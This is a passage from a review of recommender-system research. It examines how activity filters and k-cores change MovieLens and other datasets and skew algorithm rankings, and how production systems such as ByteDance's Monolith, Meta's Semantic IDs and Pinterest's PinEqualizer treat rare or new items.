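Some papers apply activity filters a few times without repeating them until all remaining users and items meet the thresholds. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) removed films with fewer than 10 ratings, then users with fewer than 20, then films with fewer than 10 again. Together with the removal of television series, adult titles and films with no valid database entry, this cut the number of films from 87,585 to 31,272. The dataset lost nearly two thirds of its films but kept about 99% of its ratings and almost all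 of its users, because most films in MovieLens have very few ratings.

The order of the activity filter and the rating threshold also matters, because an activity filter guarantees its minimum only if it is the last step. After the three passes on that dataset, the researchers made a version for models that need likes by keeping only ratings of 4 or higher and then dropping users with fewer than five. They did not check the films again, so a film that entered with ten ratings may have one like left. The same thing happens in the six-user example if the filter comes first. A minimum of 2, applied to all 17 original ratings, removes only film U and user E. A cut-off of 4 then leaves nine likes, with D and R isolated again and S and T down to one like each.

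### What "20-core" means for MovieLens

The best-known activity filter is built into MovieLens. Except for the "Latest" releases, its datasets include only users with at least 20 ratings. Researchers often describe these datasets as "20-core", but Winter (2025) points out in *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* that the rule applies only to users, so a film with one rating is kept.

Joseph Konstan, a founder of MovieLens, gave two reasons for the rule in an email to Beel and Brunel (*Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, 2019). First, most studies need enough ratings per user to split them into training and test data. Second, new users begin by rating films that the site picks for them, and the team did not want to include users who had never got past that stage. For most of its history, the site picked these films by a mix of popularity and how informative a rating would be. The rule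 only partly deals with the second problem, because the remaining users' start-up ratings stay in the data.

Beel and Brunel examined whom the rule excludes, using a random sample of 70,807 users and about seven million ratings from the unfiltered release of September 2018. Users with fewer than 20 ratings made up 42% of the sample but had given only 5% of the ratings, so the filter removes a much larger share of users than of ratings. The 3% of users with 500 or more ratings had given 28% of the ratings.

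An item-only filter can have the same name. *Learning Cross-Domain Media Similarity from Amazon Reviews* calls its ten-review minimum for books and films a "strict 10-core", although it sets no minimum for users. The filter still removed about 20% of the 2.5 million people who had reviewed both books and films, the group the method learns from.

### How much data the filters remove

Winter's work, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Siegen, has the most detailed figures on how user filters change a dataset. It covers MovieLens, Yelp, Gowalla (records of places that people visited) and two sets of Amazon reviews. Winter kept only ratings of 4 or higher, except for Gowalla, which has no ratings, and drew a random sample of three million interactions from each dataset. The thesis then applied minimums of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 interactions per user, with no minimum for items. These are the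 shares that remained:

| Dataset | Users (min. 5) | Items (min. 5) | Interactions (min. 5) | Users (min. 20) | Items (min. 20) | Interactions (min. 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 75% | 99% | 98% | 35% | 88% | 83% |
| MovieLens | 50% | 99% | 91% | 15% | 95% | 61% |
| Amazon CDs | 28% | 89% | 84% | 7% | 69% | 60% |
| Amazon toys | 25% | 87% | 83% | 7% | 68% | 61% |
| Yelp | 14% | 88% | 58% | 2% | 68% | 27% |

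The same minimum removes very different shares of users from different datasets. Yelp users averaged about three interactions, so a minimum of 5 removed 86% of them. Gowalla users averaged 29, and the same minimum removed a quarter of them and 2% of the visits. In every dataset, filtering removed a much smaller share of items than of users, because a few very active users interact with a large part of a catalogue. Even with a minimum of 100, which left only 5% of its users, Gowalla kept more than half of its places.

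Winter notes that a minimum of 20 ratings removed far more MovieLens users than the 42% in Beel and Brunel's study, but the two studies sampled differently. The average user has 102 ratings in the full dataset and 11 after the rating threshold and random sampling. A typical user would therefore need about 180 ratings in the full data to have 20 in the sample, so Winter's filter is much stricter than the one built into MovieLens.

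The two Amazon rows have a more serious problem, which is that Winter very probably swapped users and products. Winter's table of the original data lists 624,792 users and 4,204,994 items for toys, which would mean over four million toys with an average of fewer than two ratings each. For CDs, it lists 434,060 users and 1,944,316 items. Reviewers on Amazon normally outnumber products. Schnabel's Amazon dataset, for example, gained about 736 new users and 83 new items a day. If Winter did swap them, the filter removed products with few likes from these two datasets, and the item columns show how many customers remained.

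Filters that apply to both users and items can be just as severe. The Daraz test used minimums of 10 and 3, which kept 32.8% of the interactions and 4.2% of the users. *Leveraging Code-Mixed Product Metadata and User Feedback for Personalized Recommendation* acknowledges that this concentrates the evaluation on the shop's most active customers and limits how far the results generalise.

### Does filtering make popularity more unequal?

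Activity filters favour active users and popular items, but they often reduce popularity inequality as it is usually measured, with a Gini coefficient that covers only the items that remain. In the six-user example, the Gini coefficient of the films was 0.44 after the rating threshold, with R counted as zero. In the 2-core, which excludes most of the catalogue, it is 0 because P and Q have three likes each. If the four removed films are counted as having zero likes, it is 0.67.

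The two versions are related in a simple way. If a share s of the items survives and the coefficient among the survivors is G, then the coefficient for the whole original catalogue is

G_all = 1 − s(1 − G)

For the 2-core, s is 2/6 and G is 0, which gives 0.67. The formula makes it possible to compute both versions from Winter's tables, which report the coefficient only for surviving items. It fell as the minimum rose in all five datasets. The next table shows the three datasets without the apparent mix-up, for a minimum of 50 interactions per user:

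| Dataset | No filter | Surviving items only | Removed items count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| MovieLens | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Yelp | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

For Gowalla and Yelp, filtering lowers popularity inequality among the items that remain but raises it across the original catalogue. For MovieLens, it lowers inequality on both measures. So filters that remove users do not always increase popularity inequality.

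The MovieLens result makes sense if very active users have more varied histories. Somebody who likes hundreds of films has to include some that aren't famous, while somebody who likes five may have picked only hits. Removing less active users therefore takes more links from the hits than from less popular films. Every film still loses some links. The average number of likes per film fell from 86 to 29, so a model trained on the filtered data has less data about the typical film, even though popularity is more equal.

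The increases for Gowalla and Yelp are harder to interpret. The average place in Gowalla had fewer than three visits in the sample, so deleting 40% of the visits at random would also have left many places with none. A fair test would compare the filter with random deletion of the same number of interactions, but Winter did not report that comparison.

Filters that remove items have a more direct effect because they cut off the bottom of the popularity distribution. If Winter did swap users and products, the Amazon CD data show how large this effect can be. Requiring at least 10 likes per product removes 85% of the CDs and raises the coefficient across the original catalogue from 0.73 to 0.93. Popularity looks much more equal if only the remaining CDs are counted, because the coefficient among them is 0.54.

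An item filter can raise the Gini coefficient even when the coefficient is calculated only over the items that remain. Suppose 98 items have one like each, one has two and one has ten. The Gini coefficient is 0.09, since nearly all the items have the same number of likes. Requiring at least two likes leaves only the last two items, and the coefficient rises to 0.33.

### How common filtering is, and how well papers report it

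Beel and Brunel reviewed the 112 papers from the 2017 and 2018 editions of RecSys, the field's main conference, and found 88 that used offline data. Of these, 40% used a dataset that its publishers had already filtered, mostly MovieLens, and 15% filtered data themselves. Some did both, so the total was 48%. (Winter's thesis gives 65% in one place, which does not match the original.) Only one of the 35 papers that used MovieLens used the unfiltered release. Beel and Brunel call their numbers ballpark figures because one person did the count rather quickly. They also mention two older studies that filtered much more heavily. One kept about 16,000 of 1.3 million research papers, and the other kept 0.58% of its documents.

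The much larger review by Mancino and colleagues counted each preparation step once for every dataset in a paper. Filters on users made up 28.1% of the steps and filters on items 25.3%, so together they accounted for more than half of the reported steps. Like the review's figure for binarisation, these shares leave out papers that did not describe their preparation. They also leave out filtering done by dataset publishers, as in the ready-made "5-core" versions of the Amazon reviews.

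It is unclear how many of these filters were true k-cores. Mancino and colleagues describe the repeated procedure as by far the most widely adopted filter of this kind, but almost none of the papers they counted report using it. Some researchers may have repeated the filter without saying so, while others may have stopped after one pass and still called the result a k-core. A smaller review in *DATAREC* (Mancino, Bufi and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the larger one, counts the repeated version separately and finds it in at least three of 55 papers.

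The smaller review also examined how papers identify their data, which determines whether others can find out what a filter removed. The 55 papers it covered used datasets 179 times. In 32.4% of these cases, the authors provided their own copy of the data, often already processed, without citing the original source. In another 15.6%, they gave no reference or a link that no longer worked.

The minimum is also often arbitrary. Doerfel and colleagues found values of 2, 5 and even 100 in studies of tag recommendation, frequently with no reason given. They suggest testing algorithms at several minimums and on the unfiltered data. Beel and Brunel similarly ask researchers who filter their data to report results for both the full dataset and the subset, since good results for a small, active minority are little evidence of how well an algorithm serves everyone else.

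## How filtering changes the test results of recommender algorithms

Researchers usually apply an activity filter before they split the data, so the removed users are missing from both the training and test data. If a recommender gives those users poor recommendations, its average score rises when they are removed, even though nobody gets better recommendations.

This can also change which algorithm looks best. Suppose half of a service's users are active and half are not, and two algorithms have these nDCG@10 scores:

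| | Active users | Less active users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Algorithm B | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

B is better for the service as a whole, but a researcher who filters out the less active users sees only the first column and picks A.

### Easier users and easier tests

Beel and Brunel measured how much worse algorithms do for less active users. They ran six algorithms on their MovieLens sample and calculated the root mean square error of the predicted star ratings. The average error was 1.03 for users with fewer than 20 ratings and 0.84 for the rest. It fell steadily with activity, from 1.07 for users with fewer than ten ratings to 0.82 for those with at least 500. Some of the gap may arise because they seem to have run the algorithms on the less active users' ratings as a separate, much smaller dataset.

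The error over the whole sample was 0.86, so leaving out the less active users lowered it by only about 2%. This measure gives every rating equal weight, and the less active users had given few of the ratings. But they made up 42% of users, so the filter could change a score such as nDCG@10 much more, since it gives every user equal weight.

Doerfel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that test selection alone can raise scores. They studied tag recommenders, which suggest keywords when someone saves a web page or publication to a bookmarking site. Their test hides one saved post per user and checks whether an algorithm can predict its tags. In one experiment, they trained the algorithms on the same core each time but varied which posts could be hidden. Most algorithms scored higher when the hidden posts came from denser parts of the data.

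Even an algorithm that learns nothing can benefit from a filter. In Winter's experiments, the test hides 20% of each user's likes, so a user with 10 likes has two hidden items and a user with 100 has 20. If a list is a random draw from N items and the user has h hidden ones, each position holds a hidden item with probability h/N. The expected score is

expected nDCG@10 = (h/N) × 4.54 / (best possible DCG@10)

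where 4.54 is the total credit for ten correct items. Winter's MovieLens sample has about 35,000 films, which gives an expected score of 0.00016 with two hidden films and 0.00057 with 20. The measured score of the random recommender rose from 0.0002 without a filter to 0.0011 with a minimum of 100 likes per user.

### Eleven algorithms on filtered data

Winter's thesis tested eleven algorithms on the five datasets and five user minimums from the previous section. User KNN and Item KNN are nearest-neighbour methods based on similar users and similar items, respectively. Biased MF, Implicit MF and BPR use matrix factorisation. DMF, MultiVAE and DiffRec are deep-learning models, and SimpleX is another recent method. The two baselines were Random and PopScore, which recommends the most popular items to everyone.

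In the first phase, the training and test data were both filtered. The table gives the change in nDCG@10, averaged over the five datasets, compared with no filter:

| Algorithm | Minimum 5 | Minimum 50 | Minimum 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MF | −6% | +23% | +77% |
| User KNN | −3% | +36% | +70% |
| Item KNN | +7% | +44% | +40% |
| DiffRec | +25% | −52% | −80% |

Implicit MF's score rose 96% at a minimum of 100, the largest gain among the trained models. MultiVAE's score fell 22% at a minimum of 5 and by about half at 50 and above. At the common minimums of 5 and 10, more algorithms lost accuracy than gained it. Filtering therefore doesn't always inflate scores, and the large gains came at minimums that few researchers use.

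The averages also combine datasets with opposite trends. Between no filter and a minimum of 100, User KNN's score rose from 0.0312 to 0.0780 on Yelp but fell from 0.0504 to 0.0251 on MovieLens. One possible reason is that popular films are a poorer guess for very active MovieLens users, whose histories are more varied. The filter also left far less training data.

User KNN came first at every minimum on Gowalla and both Amazon datasets. On MovieLens, the leader changed repeatedly:

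| Algorithm | No filter | Minimum 20 | Minimum 50 | Minimum 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User KNN | 0.0504 (1st) | 0.0279 (3rd) | 0.0239 (4th) | 0.0251 (3rd) |
| Item KNN | 0.0448 (2nd) | 0.0314 (1st) | 0.0246 (2nd) | 0.0145 (6th) |
| PopScore | 0.0396 (4th) | 0.0272 (6th) | 0.0251 (1st) | 0.0278 (2nd) |
| DMF | 0.0328 (8th) | 0.0229 (8th) | 0.0204 (7th) | 0.0280 (1st) |

A researcher could make any of four algorithms rank first by choosing the minimum. Some of these changes in ranking may be noise, because Winter used a single random split, and at a minimum of 50 only 0.0017 separated first place from fifth. Winter also ran every algorithm with its default settings, and tuning could have changed the order.

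### Strange scores on the unfiltered test

In the second phase, Winter kept the filtered training data but drew the test likes from the unfiltered samples, which include the less active users. The thesis says that these test sets contained no likes from the training data and were the same size as the filtered ones. If filtering had made the first test easier, scores should now fall. Some did, but others rose enormously. These are the results for a minimum of 5, with the software library that supplied each algorithm:

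| Algorithm | Library | MovieLens, filtered test | MovieLens, unfiltered test | Gowalla, filtered test | Gowalla, unfiltered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User KNN | LensKit | 0.0428 | 0.0022 | 0.0523 | 0.0031 |
| Implicit MF | LensKit | 0.0380 | 0.0021 | 0.0298 | 0.0017 |
| PopScore | LensKit | 0.0353 | 0.0019 | 0.0060 | 0.0004 |
| BPR | RecBole | 0.0350 | 0.0319 | 0.0150 | 0.0230 |
| MultiVAE | RecBole | 0.0339 | 0.0351 | 0.0060 | 0.0058 |
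| DMF | RecBole | 0.0285 | 0.0268 | 0.0037 | 0.0046 |
| DiffRec | RecBole | 0.0395 | 0.4842 | 0.0105 | 0.0111 |
| SimpleX | RecBole | 0.0195 | 0.0228 | 0.0082 | 0.2683 |

SimpleX's score on the Amazon toys data changed the most, from 0.0004 to 0.4901. The rankings also changed. On Gowalla, SimpleX rose from sixth to first and User KNN fell from first to sixth. Across all datasets and minimums, User KNN came sixth or lower in 12 of 25 cases.

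A fault in the test seems the more likely explanation for these results, which Winter takes as support for the view that modern algorithms cope better with sparse data and less active users. PopScore doesn't depend on a user's history, and a minimum of 5 removes only 9% of the MovieLens likes, which can hardly change which films are most popular. PopScore scored 0.0396 on MovieLens in the first phase, when no filter excluded the less active users, so including them cannot explain a score of 0.0019.

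The difficulty of serving unknown users also can't explain User KNN's fall on Gowalla. Three quarters of the users there passed the filter, so even if everyone else had scored zero, the average should have stayed near 0.039, but it was 0.0031. The high scores are just as hard to explain. The removed users were absent from the training data, so SimpleX had learned nothing about them, yet adding them to the test supposedly raised its score on the toys data more than a thousandfold.

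The results in the table also divide by software library. Every LensKit algorithm lost more than 90% of its score, while no RecBole algorithm lost more than 10%. BPR is an older method but held up well, so the pattern fits the library better than the algorithm's age. An overlap between test and training data could produce both kinds of result. Software that never recommends items from a user's training record would miss every overlapping like, while software that allows them would give higher scores to models that memorised the training data. This is only a guess, since Winter states that there was no overlap.

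The lack of tuning can't explain the jump, because both phases used the same training data and settings. The second phase also had no comparison with models trained on unfiltered data, so even a sound test could not have shown whether filtering the training data makes recommendations worse.

### Do rankings on cores match rankings on the full data?

Beel and Brunel tested six algorithms on MovieLens data with and without the less active users, and the algorithms ranked in the same order either way. But all six were collaborative filtering methods, and the filter removed few ratings. Beel and Brunel also cite an earlier study in which the best algorithms for users with fewer than eight ratings differed from the best ones for everyone else.

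Doerfel and colleagues had already made a broader comparison in 2016, using five tag recommenders and four datasets from the bookmarking sites BibSonomy, CiteULike and Delicious. They ranked the algorithms on the raw data and on three types of core at several minimum thresholds, then compared every pair of rankings. Two rankings of five algorithms can differ in the order of at most ten pairs of algorithms. The average was 0.4 to 0.7 pairs on Delicious and CiteULike, and about 1.3 to 1.6 on the two BibSonomy datasets.

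The overall order was therefore fairly stable, but individual conclusions could still reverse. On CiteULike, suggesting a user's own most frequent tags worked better than suggesting the tags most often given to the same page or publication when the minimum was 6 or lower, but worse when it was higher. The largest cores, with minimums of 2 and 3, produced the rankings closest to those on raw data. A stable order among five quite different algorithms is also weak evidence that a new algorithm's small lead over an old one will hold, since algorithms with similar scores are the most likely to change places.

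Their study also found that a core can reveal which tags belong to the post hidden for testing. They built a deliberately useless recommender that always suggests the rarest tags. It scored zero for precision and recall on the raw data, but on many cores it beat the recommender that suggests the most popular tags. In a core with a minimum of 2, every tag occurs at least twice. When the test hides a post, any of its tags that occurred exactly twice now occurs once in the training data, so a tag with a single occurrence must belong to the hidden post. This doesn't happen on raw data, because a tag that occurred only in the hidden post disappears from the training data. It is unclear how much serious algorithms benefit from the same flaw.

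### The case for filtering

Researchers filter data because they need to split each user's history, because sparse records are noisy, and because smaller datasets make slow algorithms practical to run. Doerfel and colleagues partly accept the third reason. Algorithms rank similarly on cores and on raw data, so a researcher can compare many of them quickly on cores before running the slower tests on raw data.

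These reasons support weaker filters than many papers use. Splitting a user's history takes only three interactions, not 20. The MovieLens minimum of 20 removes many users but few ratings, so it barely speeds up algorithms whose running time depends mainly on the number of ratings. None of these reasons requires leaving the removed users out of the final results.

The noise argument assumes that less active users make recommendations worse for others. Meister, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Bad Influence*, tested directly which users do that. They removed one user at a time, retrained the model and recorded the change for everyone else. For a removed user i and another user j, the influence is

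Δ(i, j) = nDCG@10 of j without i − nDCG@10 of j with i

A positive value means that user j gets better recommendations when user i's data are removed. These values were combined into several measures of each user's influence, and the most harmful users were then removed from the training data. The removed users received the most popular items as recommendations and still counted in the average score, so a higher average could not come from dropping difficult users from the test.

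Across five datasets, removing 3.56% of users improved Item KNN by 3% on average. On MovieLens-1M it improved by more than 7%. User KNN gained only about 0.2%, and a matrix factorisation method got slightly worse. The gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers searched for the best measure and cut-off for each dataset and algorithm. The method also takes a lot of computation, since MovieLens-1M alone requires retraining each algorithm 6,040 times.

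Meister and colleagues' results give little support to activity filters. In their MovieLens-1M example, the users who did the most harm were among those who influenced many others. Earlier research they review found that users with more ratings tend to have more influence, so a filter that removes the least active users would probably miss most of the harmful ones.

### Keeping less data about each user

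Privacy law is another reason to discard data. The European Union's data protection regulation and similar laws require data minimisation, which means collecting only what a stated purpose needs. This usually shortens each person's record without reducing the number of people. In *Legal but Unfair*, Bufi, Paparella and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this using two datasets, MovieLens-1M and Ambar. They kept between 1 and 100 ratings per user, chose them in seven ways, and trained five algorithms on the reduced data.

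Accuracy often fell by more than 90% when only one rating per user was kept. With 15 ratings per user, the change in accuracy depended on which ones were kept. User KNN's nDCG@10 on MovieLens fell by 70% when the 15 were random and by 22% when they were the user's most widely rated films. On Ambar, keeping each user's 15 favourites sometimes improved accuracy. Keeping 100 made almost no difference on Ambar, but the median user there had only about 50 training ratings, so this limit removed nothing for most users.

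They also measured the difference in average nDCG@10 between men and women in MovieLens, and between users from different continents in Ambar. Minimisation generally narrowed the gap, mainly because everyone's recommendations got worse. Relative inequality can grow even when the gap narrows. With 15 random ratings per user, User KNN's gap between men and women shrank from about 0.044 to 0.031, but its overall score fell from 0.32 to 0.10, so the gap rose from 14% of the overall score to 31%.

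Some filtering choices widened the gap between men and women. When a matrix factorisation model used only each user's 15 most widely rated films, its accuracy fell by 24% and the gap doubled. The exposure of older and newer films also changed unpredictably when little data remained.

The study's results don't cover people with short histories, because the researchers first excluded everyone with fewer than 45 ratings to make sure each user had enough data for training and testing. They note, however, that earlier work found that selecting only the most informative interactions could worsen results for groups with few interactions, the same users that an initial activity filter excludes.

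### Better ways to report results

A paper should describe its data filter precisely enough for others to repeat it. "5-core" is too vague unless the paper also gives the rating threshold, the order of the steps, the minimum number of interactions for users and for items, and whether the filter was repeated until no more users or items dropped out. Reporting the numbers of users, items and interactions before and after each step would let readers check the description. Mancino and colleagues found a similar problem in how papers split their data, where the same label can refer to different procedures.

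The final test should include the users that the filter removed. Winter recommends training on filtered data and testing on unfiltered data as a compromise that saves computing time. A more informative design would train one copy of each algorithm on the filtered data and another on the full data, then test both on the same unfiltered users. Any difference in their results would come from the training data. Users with too little history for a personal list can receive the most popular items and still count in the average, as in Meister and colleagues' experiment. Users with only one interaction have no history left once the test hides it, but they can be tested as new users.

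Researchers should also report results by user activity, for example for users with 1 to 9, 10 to 19 and 20 or more interactions, and give the number of users in each group. Readers could then work out the average for a service with a different mix of users, and see whether a new algorithm helps everyone or only the most active. The groups should reflect users' activity before any filtering or sampling. Even with these steps, an offline test is not a reliable guide to what users want, and Parajuli and colleagues found no test design that was best in every case.

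## Activity thresholds inside working recommender systems

X's feed has no minimum number of likes or views, but other companies do apply minimum-activity rules, often to save memory and computing time. What happens to an item that falls short depends on which part of the system applies the rule:

| Outcome | What the system can still use | Can users still come across the item? |
|---|---|---|
| No embedding | The item's other features, such as its category, text or creator | Yes, if the system scores items by those features |
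| Shared embedding | The same features, plus one embedding that stands for many rare items | Yes, but the model has less to distinguish it from other rare items |
| No place among the candidates | Nothing, because the ranking model never scores the item | Not in that list, though perhaps through search or a link |

An item can lose its embedding and still appear in recommendations, because large services usually combine embeddings with many other features and often find candidates in several ways. Plain matrix factorisation could not score such an item.

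### Monolith's filter for rare IDs

The clearest published example of an occurrence threshold comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a system that keeps training its models on user activity after they go live, with updates every few minutes. Each user or item has an ID, and the system stores its embedding in a table under that ID. ByteDance's models usually take up several terabytes, and an embedding for every new ID would soon use up the available memory. Monolith limits the tables in three ways:

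1. **Occurrence threshold.** An ID gets an embedding only after it has appeared in the data a set number of times. Engineers choose the number separately for each model.
2. **Probabilistic filter.** A second filter saves more memory by admitting IDs partly by chance. The paper does not explain its design. A common one admits an ID with a small probability p each time it appears, so its chance of having an embedding after n appearances is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1, this chance is 10% after one appearance and 65% after ten.
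3. **Expiry.** The system deletes an embedding when its ID has been inactive for a set period, such as that of a user who has left or a video that is out of date.

The paper gives no values for these settings. The rules apply to users as well as items, so an occasional visitor may have no embedding either.

Liu, Zou and colleagues argue that dropping rare IDs does not harm the model. Popular IDs may appear millions of times, while unpopular ones may appear no more than ten times, which is too little data to train a good embedding, so they are unlikely to affect the result. The point about training data is convincing, but it shows only that a rare item's own embedding is poor. The item may still be important, and the system may have something better to use in place of that embedding.

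None of ByteDance's experiments tests the filter. One measures the harm from collisions, where unrelated IDs share an embedding. On MovieLens data, collisions lowered accuracy even though the collision rate was only 7.73% for users and 2.86% for films. Another found that updating an advertising model every 30 minutes instead of every five hours raised its accuracy score from 79.66 to 79.80. The third examined how much a server failure would matter. To test the filter, ByteDance would have to train the same model with several thresholds and report the results for rare and common items separately.

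### What an average accuracy score can miss

The accuracy score in these experiments is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive record, such as a click, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. (The figures above are percentages.)

Suppose rare items account for a share s of the positive records and the same share of the negative ones. The share of pairs that include at least one rare item is then

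1 − (1 − s)²

If s is 0.1%, only 0.2% of the pairs include a rare item. Suppose a filter makes the model useless for these pairs, so that their AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The overall AUC then falls from 0.80 to 0.7994, and engineers could easily mistake that change for noise, even if rare items make up most of the catalogue. If s is 1%, the overall AUC falls to 0.794. Engineers would probably notice that drop, because it is larger than the gain from faster updates. They can detect harm to niche items from an average score only if those items generate enough of the test records.

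Live tests are further limited because they score the model only on items that users were shown. If a filter keeps an item out of everyone's recommendations, the item produces no test records and cannot lower the score. It also gains no new occurrences from recommendations, which may keep it below the threshold.

### Shared embeddings for rare items

Instead of leaving rare IDs without an embedding, a system can give them a common one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AutoAssign+*, a paper from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, describe this as a typical approach in industry. If F(i) is the number of times ID i has occurred so far and τ is the threshold, the rule is

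- F(i) > τ: use the ID's own embedding
- F(i) ≤ τ: use the shared embedding

The shared embedding is trained on the records of all rare IDs together, so it has plenty of data, but it represents a typical rare item rather than any particular one. If two rare films have the same genre and other recorded features, the model gives them identical scores for any given user, even if their few viewers had different tastes.

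Engineers need expert knowledge or a lot of testing to choose the threshold τ, and a good value may stop working well as activity patterns change. AutoAssign+ replaces the fixed threshold with a small neural network that assigns each user or item ID to one of three levels. IDs at the lower two levels share embeddings, while each ID at the top level has its own. The network moves an ID up or down, or leaves it in place, based on its count and current level. When an ID reaches the top, its individual embedding starts as a copy of its last shared embedding instead of random numbers. During training, the network gets a reward when the prediction error for that user or item falls below its recent average. On three benchmark datasets, this method improved recommendations and cut memory use by about 20–30%.

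Many systems use random hashing, which ignores counts and assigns each ID to one of a limited number of embeddings by a fixed but arbitrary formula. A rare item may then share its embedding with an unrelated popular item, whose records will largely determine what the embedding represents.

### Identifiers built from content

A Semantic ID makes similar items share embeddings. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on ads at Meta. A content model turns an ad's text, image or video into a list of numbers, and a second model replaces this list with a short sequence of codes, from general to specific. The first code might stand for food, the first two together for pizza, and all three for pizza ads in English.

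Each code after the first describes what the earlier ones left over. Suppose an ad's content were a single number, 6.2, and the first-level codes stood for 0, 5 and 10. The nearest is 5, which leaves 1.2. If the second-level codes stand for −1, 0 and 1, the nearest is 1, which leaves 0.2. The real system does the same with long lists of numbers. In the main offline tests, it had 2,048 codes at each of three levels.

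The recommender looks up one embedding for the first code, one for the first two codes and one for all three, then adds them together. A new pizza ad can therefore start with embeddings already trained on other food and pizza ads.

This matters at Meta because the ads are very unequal in popularity and do not last long. The top 0.1% of ads had 25% of the impressions (the times an ad was shown), the next 5.5% had 50%, and the other 94.4% had the remaining 25%. Half of the ads in one sample had left the system after six days.

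Zheng and colleagues compared Semantic IDs with random hashing and with a separate embedding for every ad. They measured normalised entropy, which is the model's prediction error divided by the error from always predicting the average click or conversion rate. Lower is better:

| Ads | Random hashing | Individual embeddings | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.1% | 0.80105 | 0.80101 | 0.80108 |
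| Next 5.5% | 0.83589 | 0.83583 | 0.83580 |
| Other 94.4% | 0.83904 | 0.83886 | 0.83872 |
| New, not in the training data | 0.83524 | 0.83453 | 0.83180 |
| All | 0.82663 | 0.82645 | 0.82621 |

Semantic IDs reduced the error by 0.05% for all ads and by 0.41% for new ads, compared with random hashing. Meta considers a gain above 0.02% significant. The overall reduction is much smaller than the reduction for new ads because new ads seem to have made up only about 4% of the test records, judging by how close the overall figures are to those for ads in the training data.

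For the least popular 94.4% of items, Semantic IDs did slightly better than individual embeddings. This supports ByteDance's view that an embedding trained on a few records is of little use. It also shows that rare and new items can get better predictions when the system replaces those embeddings with something informative.

Semantic IDs also raised the main performance measure of Meta's live advertising system by 0.15%. They made predictions more consistent too. When Meta entered an exact copy of an ad under a different ID, the average difference between the two predictions was 43% smaller than before. These results measure the accuracy and stability of predictions, not whether less popular ads were shown more often.

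### New items can inherit popularity bias

Content-based models don't necessarily treat new items equally. Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, studied models that learn to imitate collaborative filtering. Such a model uses a product's text and images to predict the embedding that a collaborative filtering model might have given it. If the original model favours popular items, the new model can learn which kinds of content usually go with popularity.

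They tested three of these models on short videos and on Amazon clothing and electronics. In the electronics data, they treated 12,601 products as new. With one model, GoRec, 50 of these products filled 27.6% of the places in users' top 20 lists, while 1,326 appeared in nobody's list. The favoured products often resembled existing bestsellers, but many had only a few interested users.

The bias shows up in the length of the embeddings. A long embedding makes the dot product larger, so an item can get high scores from many users even if it isn't a close match for their tastes. Meehan and Pauwels reduced this effect by moving every embedding's length towards the average length μ of existing items' embeddings:

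new length = (old length + α·μ) / (1 + α)

If μ is 2 and α is 1, a length of 6 becomes 4 and a length of 1 becomes 1.5. Larger values of α bring the lengths closer together. The correction had these effects on GoRec's recommendations of electronics:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top-20 places held by the 50 most recommended products | 27.6% | 13.6% |
| Products never recommended | 1,326 | 6 |
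| nDCG@20 | 0.0175 | 0.0166 |

Accuracy fell by about 5% here, but it stayed about the same or rose slightly for clothing and videos. This is a small drop for such a large change in exposure, probably because many of the original recommendations were wrong guesses about which products would be popular. A much simpler method, which recommended new items whose content resembled what the user had already chosen, had a higher nDCG@20 and more equal exposure than any of the three original models on all three datasets.

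### Which items become candidates

A recommender cannot show an item that never becomes a candidate, however good the item's embedding is. Pinterest, where users save images and videos called Pins to themed boards, has hundreds of billions of Pins and cannot practically test every new one on users. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chooses which Pins to index, which determines the Pins its systems can retrieve.

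Pinterest reserves part of the index for promising new Pins. It ranks them by an estimated engagement rate:

(α·N + e) / (n + N)

Here n is the number of times users have seen the Pin, e is the number of positive responses, such as saves, and α is the rate that a model predicts from the Pin's content and outside information about it. N sets how much weight the prediction gets. If α is 2% and N is 100, an unseen Pin has an estimate of 2%. After 50 views and three saves, the estimate is (2 + 3)/150, or 3.3%.

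A Pin leaves the reserved part when it has enough positive responses to "graduate", or when even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is too low. This is nearly the reverse of Monolith's threshold, since Pins with little activity get help until they reach the threshold. But a Pin with a poor predicted rate may never enter the reserved part, and then it can't get the responses that would show the prediction was wrong.

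New Pins can still disappear at later stages. When Pinterest compared the survival of new and older Pins, it found that the bottleneck differed between Related Pins and search. In Related Pins, which shows Pins similar to the one a user is viewing, new Pins reached the ranking model at about the same rate as older ones, but most then ranked too low to appear. In search, they dropped out at the retrieval stage. Engineers confirmed this by retrieving far more new Pins than usual for a sample of searches and finding relevant ones among them.

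In live experiments on Related Pins, the reserved part of the index raised engagement with new Pins by 7.75%, and by 16.92% for Pins that had neither graduated nor proved unpopular. Compared with results for users kept on the older system, the combined changes raised engagement with these still-untested Pins by 37% in the home feed, 27% in Related Pins and 13% in search. Pinterest says the programme contributed to a 350% increase in views of new Pins since 2024, but other changes may also have contributed.

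Claims about minimums on other platforms can rest on much weaker evidence. For example, How To Market Game's *why your first 10 reviews are the most important* (2022) claims that a game on Steam, Valve's online store, gets a burst of extra visibility after its tenth review. Its traffic chart for one game is weak evidence of such a threshold, because a sale or publicity could have brought in both the reviews and the visitors. Another industry blog, FirstLook's *How many Steam reviews does your game need at launch?*, calls the rule a myth.

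### Pruning popular nodes and features

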